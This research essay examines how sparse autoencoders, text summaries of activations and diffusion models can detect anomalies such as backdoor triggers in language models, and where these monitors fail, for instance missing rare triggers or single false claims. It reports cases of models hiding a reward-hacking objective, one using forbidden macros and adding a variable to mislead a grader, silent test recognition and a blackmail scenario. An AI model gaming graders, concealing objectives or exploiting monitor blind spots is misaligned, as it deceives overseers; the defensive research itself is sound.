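A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a code z that has many more entries than h but is almost entirely zeros. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the small results to zero. The decoder has a dictionary of directions in activation space, one for each entry of z. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results.

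Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. In one common version, the term counts the active features:

L = average of ‖h − g(z)‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z)

Another version has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.

Two measures of fidelity are standard. One is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. The other is the rise in the model's loss when researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The rise in loss does not reflect errors that do not affect the output, such as losing feature a in the made-up network.

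### A feature active on one token in a million

Both measures are averages, so they can hide the complete loss of a rare feature. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a 0.198 rise in loss for a published sparse autoencoder on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose the autoencoder also lacks a feature that is active on one token in a million, and that its absence raises the loss on that token by 10. The model then gives the correct next token about 1/22,000 of its previous probability, but the average loss rises by only 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001, about 1/20,000 of the measured rise.

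An evaluation might contain no examples of a rare feature. Luo and colleagues used 2,048 passages of at most 128 tokens each, or at most about 262,000 tokens in total. A sample of 262,000 tokens has a 77% chance of containing no example of a feature that is active on one token in a million.

Averages can still rule out common failures. Suppose the average divergence between the model's original and altered output distributions is 0.198. Divergences are never negative, so at most 2% of tokens can have a divergence of 10 or more. The average would have to be below 0.00001 to guarantee that fewer than one token in a million diverges that much. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the kind of text used in the evaluation, which for an anomaly detector means trusted text.

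Unexplained variance also gives little weight to directions in which normal activations barely vary. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies lie in low-variance directions of the change in activations from one layer to the next.

### Steiner's objection

In an online exchange with Erik Jenner, Charlie Steiner argued that dictionaries are a bad basis for anomaly detection. A dictionary learns its features from a dataset, so an anomaly would get a feature only if it were in that dataset.

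One reply in the discussion was to look for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually badly, since a missing feature should leave a large residual. Jenner added that the dictionary could be trained on both trusted and untrusted data, with the trusted data then used to learn which features are normal. Jenner's other option was to train only on normal data and look for unusual combinations of familiar features. Steiner thought this last idea somewhat plausible, but was unsure how well it would work against anomalies designed to evade it.

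Each reply works for a different kind of anomaly. The trigger in the made-up network changes only c, so it would appear in the residual, unless ordinary errors hid it, but not as an unusual combination of a and b. A trigger that fires when two familiar features are active together would be an unusual combination, but it might leave no residual. Training on untrusted data works best if the anomaly is common enough in that data for the dictionary to learn a feature for it.

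Johnston and colleagues tested something close to Jenner's first suggestion on quirky language models, since their dictionary came from a separate training run and they used the trusted data to determine which features were normal. Counting new features worked about as well as using raw activations. Their distance measure on sparse features ignored correlations between features, so it did not test the idea about combinations.

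### Whether sparsity helps

Another question in the exchange was why a sparse autoencoder should detect anomalies better than a plain one with a narrow code, if the detector uses only the reconstruction error. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* also notes that sparsity matters for interpreting a model but not necessarily for detecting anomalies.

Sparsity should help in at least one case. Suppose normal inputs vary along either of two directions but never both at once. Yamaç and colleagues explain that a plain linear autoencoder also reconstructs a point like (10, 10). A sparse autoencoder that has the same two directions but can use only one at a time reconstructs every normal input and turns (10, 10) into (10, 0) or (0, 10). This leaves a residual of length 10, which a detector can flag.

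Sparse autoencoders used in practice are much less strict. Many allow 50 or more active features per token, so an unexpected feature may fit within the limit. Those trained with a sparsity penalty have no fixed limit and add a feature whenever its activation is strong enough. A fair test would compare sparse and plain autoencoders that reconstruct trusted data equally well, but no one seems to have published one for language-model activations.

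### What the reconstruction error contains

Scoring anomalies by reconstruction error works best if the error is small and steady on normal inputs. Engels and colleagues examined this error on about 247,000 activations from three language models (two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model). A linear function of the original activation predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

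This predictability could make a detector more sensitive. If the detector subtracts the predicted squared error from the actual squared error of each activation, the standard deviation across normal activations falls to 22% to 55% of its original value. An anomaly that adds a fixed amount to the error would then be 1.8 to 4.5 times as large relative to normal variation. The correction would help less if the anomaly also raised the predicted error, and Engels and colleagues did not test it on anomalies.

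Larger dictionaries had trouble reconstructing mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the part of the error that no linear function of the activation could predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains few undiscovered features. They trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

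A large residual often means that a token is hard to reconstruct, so it does not show that a feature is missing. Harmless changes can also increase the residual. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites evidence that features learned from texts of one length do not generalise to activations from longer texts. A detector fitted to short prompts might therefore flag a long prompt just because of its length.

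### How rare a concept can be

A dictionary has limited room, so features compete for places. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens and contributes s to the squared length of the activation when active, leaving it out adds about p·s to the average error. Including it costs p·λ in penalties. The saving is

p·(s − λ)

If we ignore the penalty, a faint feature with s = 1 that is active on one token in a thousand saves 0.001, while a strong feature with s = 100 that is active on one token in a million saves only 0.0001. The faint, common feature therefore gets the place in the dictionary.

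In the made-up network, c has an average square of 0.01 on trusted data. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for recording c is larger than the resulting reduction in error on nearly all trusted inputs, however large the dictionary is.

In experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, the dictionary size needed to give a concept a feature depended systematically on how often the concept occurs. A commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* recalls the company's rule of thumb that a dictionary needs a billion features to capture one that occurs once in a billion tokens. This would follow if the nth most common feature had a frequency of about 1/n. By that rule, a dictionary of 131,072 features would need to be about eight times larger to capture features that occur once in a million tokens.

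A dictionary can also miss information that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in a test on synthetic data, where those features were known.

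One remedy is to make the rare concept more common in the training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* does this by training specialised autoencoders on documents retrieved from a chosen subject area. This can help an auditor who already suspects a particular kind of behaviour. It does not answer Steiner's objection, because someone has to choose the subject, and retrieval cannot supply a trigger that never occurs in the available data.

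### Probes on features and reconstructions

Another way to measure what a dictionary loses is to train one probe on the raw activations and another on the dictionary's output, then compare how well they recognise a concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested the probes on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks.

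A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The table shows how much worse a probe did when it used the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions instead.

| Prompts | Loss in performance, original autoencoder | Loss after more training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks | 0.048 | 0.039 |

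The reconstruction seemed to lose almost nothing on familiar kinds of prompt, but the original autoencoder's loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary on chats reduced this larger loss by less than a fifth. An anomaly detector has to work on unfamiliar inputs, so a fidelity test that uses only familiar ones can be badly misleading.

Probes on individual features also generalised less well than probes on raw activations. A single feature was not enough to fit the training prompts, and about 20 features fitted them but did worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

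*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison across 113 classification tasks. The researchers tested probes with few examples, noisy labels, unfamiliar inputs, and imbalanced classes, with as few as 5% of examples in the rarer class. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with sparse features among the options and once without. Adding sparse features did not meaningfully improve results on average, whatever the number of examples or the balance of classes, and it made them slightly worse when balanced data was plentiful.

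A feature can be narrower than it looks. In one task, a feature recognised sentences that mention a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

These probes used at most 128 features, so some of the loss came from selecting features rather than from the dictionary. Smith and colleagues' probes on full reconstructions avoid this selection loss. Both studies trained their probes on labelled examples, so a detector fitted only to trusted data may miss evidence that the probes used.

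### Dictionaries trained to preserve the output

Researchers can also train a dictionary end to end, by running the rest of the model on the reconstructed activations and penalising changes in the model's output instead of errors in the activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that this aligns the features more closely with the computations the network performs. It also describes a loss with a causal term, which rewards features that change the output predictably when altered. Researchers added this term because altering features that matched parts of speech or sentence structure often had no effect on predictions.

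In the made-up network, a dictionary trained end to end would keep b and drop a and c, as would any code trained to predict the output. The causal term would not restore c, because it tests only features already in the dictionary.

One can also score a single input by comparing the model's normal output with its output on the reconstruction. *BeniFul* did this with the labels of image classifiers. This score is a form of consistency error, so it misses triggers that leave the compared output unchanged. The survey has no figures on how well end-to-end dictionaries preserve rare features.

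### Text summaries of activations

A code can also be text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

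Both first learn from another model's summaries of text passages. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that still improved the reconstruction. The main training then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small squared error. The initial summaries explain about 30% to 40% of the variance, and the finished system explains 60% to 80%.

These codes lose a lot by the usual standard. They also lose the activation's length, because training first scales every activation to length 1. But text can describe a concept that no dictionary has a feature for, so the summaries might reveal rare behaviour that a more accurate reconstruction misses.

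### A hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score AI responses. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

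AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. In earlier work by other researchers, agents with a sparse autoencoder had succeeded only if its training data included the invented documents, as expected from Steiner's objection. This time the researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the text summariser on general data without the documents. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The summaries mentioned that idea, sometimes along with the Oxford study, and agents using them could identify the root cause without seeing the training data.

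This is the best evidence that an abstraction can reveal something absent from the data used to fit it. However, the summariser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The choice of layer also mattered, since summaries from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

Other tests used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied summarisers built for four original models to twelve of these versions, three of each model, without retraining the summarisers. The secret word appeared in the summaries at 14% to 27% of positions. The summarisers could not simply have copied it from the prompt, because the three versions of each model received the same text.

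Summarising only what fine-tuning changed also works. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the secret word for most of the models. This method requires access to the original model, as do some backdoor detectors.

### Audits of production models

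Anthropic has used text summaries to audit models before releasing them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the summaries well before the answer began, and often before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led the auditors to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

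In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a script although the instructions forbade them, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The summaries described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's output never mentioned this purpose.

The auditors also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They summarised 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any summary referred to an evaluation. This flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

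Nobody can check these results against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions to see whether the rate moved as expected. It generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they added to the activations a direction associated with being tested.

Sampling tokens also loses information. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the summaries revealed less awareness than the model's own words. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the relevant passage was short. If 10 tokens out of 5,000 carry a signal, a random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including one. Summarising every token would avoid this, but each summary takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider summarising every token impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

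Averaging the activations before summarising them takes less compute, but it also loses information. A signal on one token shrinks to 1/64 of its size when averaged over 64 tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that wider averages made secret words harder to recover, because the word appeared mainly at the start of the response. But signs that a model had invented a fact extended over the whole invented passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

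### Better reconstruction and worse summaries

Bazzani and Mossing also tested most directly whether fidelity predicts usefulness, by following twelve training runs on the language model Qwen3-8B. Results on all their evaluations improved sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the summaries became worse at revealing the historical period of a text and the method behind a mental calculation. They suggest that the summaries replaced details useful to an auditor with details that helped more with reconstruction.

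*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how much the details in a summary matter. The reconstructor turned a true description of an activation and a rival description into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The true description won all 320 comparisons when the rival described an activation from another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the rival differed by a single false claim. The second result is not clearly better than guessing, since it comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

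Training therefore penalises a summary only slightly for any single wrong claim. A triggered input may differ from a normal one in just one respect, so its summary could get that difference wrong and still score well. The test used one published summariser and checked only claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the conversation text. Claims about the model's reasoning may be harder to get right.

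False claims are common in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. They trust a claim more if it concerns a general theme or recurs over several tokens. They also warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

Some researchers train models to answer questions about activations instead of summarising them. This resembles a predictive code, since the question determines what information to keep. Simple wording changes shifted the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models by about 10%, and the models sometimes gave confident but made-up answers. Detecting anomalies this way would also require the right questions, and it is hard to think of one that would have revealed the Russian training examples before anyone suspected them.

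### Generative models of activations

Luo and colleagues learned the distribution of normal activations without a dictionary. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove random noise from activations, using one billion activations as training data. To reconstruct an activation, they mixed it with noise in equal parts and used the model to remove the noise.

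Using the diffusion model raised the Llama base model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. The diffusion model also moves unusual activations closer to typical ones, which is necessary for a detector that scores the residual.

The correction is only partial. Suppose the model has learned the made-up network's distribution perfectly, and the trigger moves c to ten standard deviations from its mean. With equal parts signal and noise, the cleaned-up value averages about 7.1 standard deviations from the mean, which leaves an average residual of about 2.9. Ordinary residuals along c have a standard deviation of 0.77, because the added noise changes normal activations too. The trigger therefore stands out by 3.8 standard deviations instead of ten. Adding more noise would remove more of the anomaly but make normal activations harder to rebuild.

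Luo and colleagues propose using their model to flag unusual activations but have not tested this. A detector could also score activations by how improbable they are under the model. Johnston and colleagues' normalizing flow did poorly with this kind of score, probably because the activations had shifted since its training. Luo and colleagues' model may have the same weakness, since its increase in loss grew from 0.051 to 0.086 when they moved it from the base model to the chat version.
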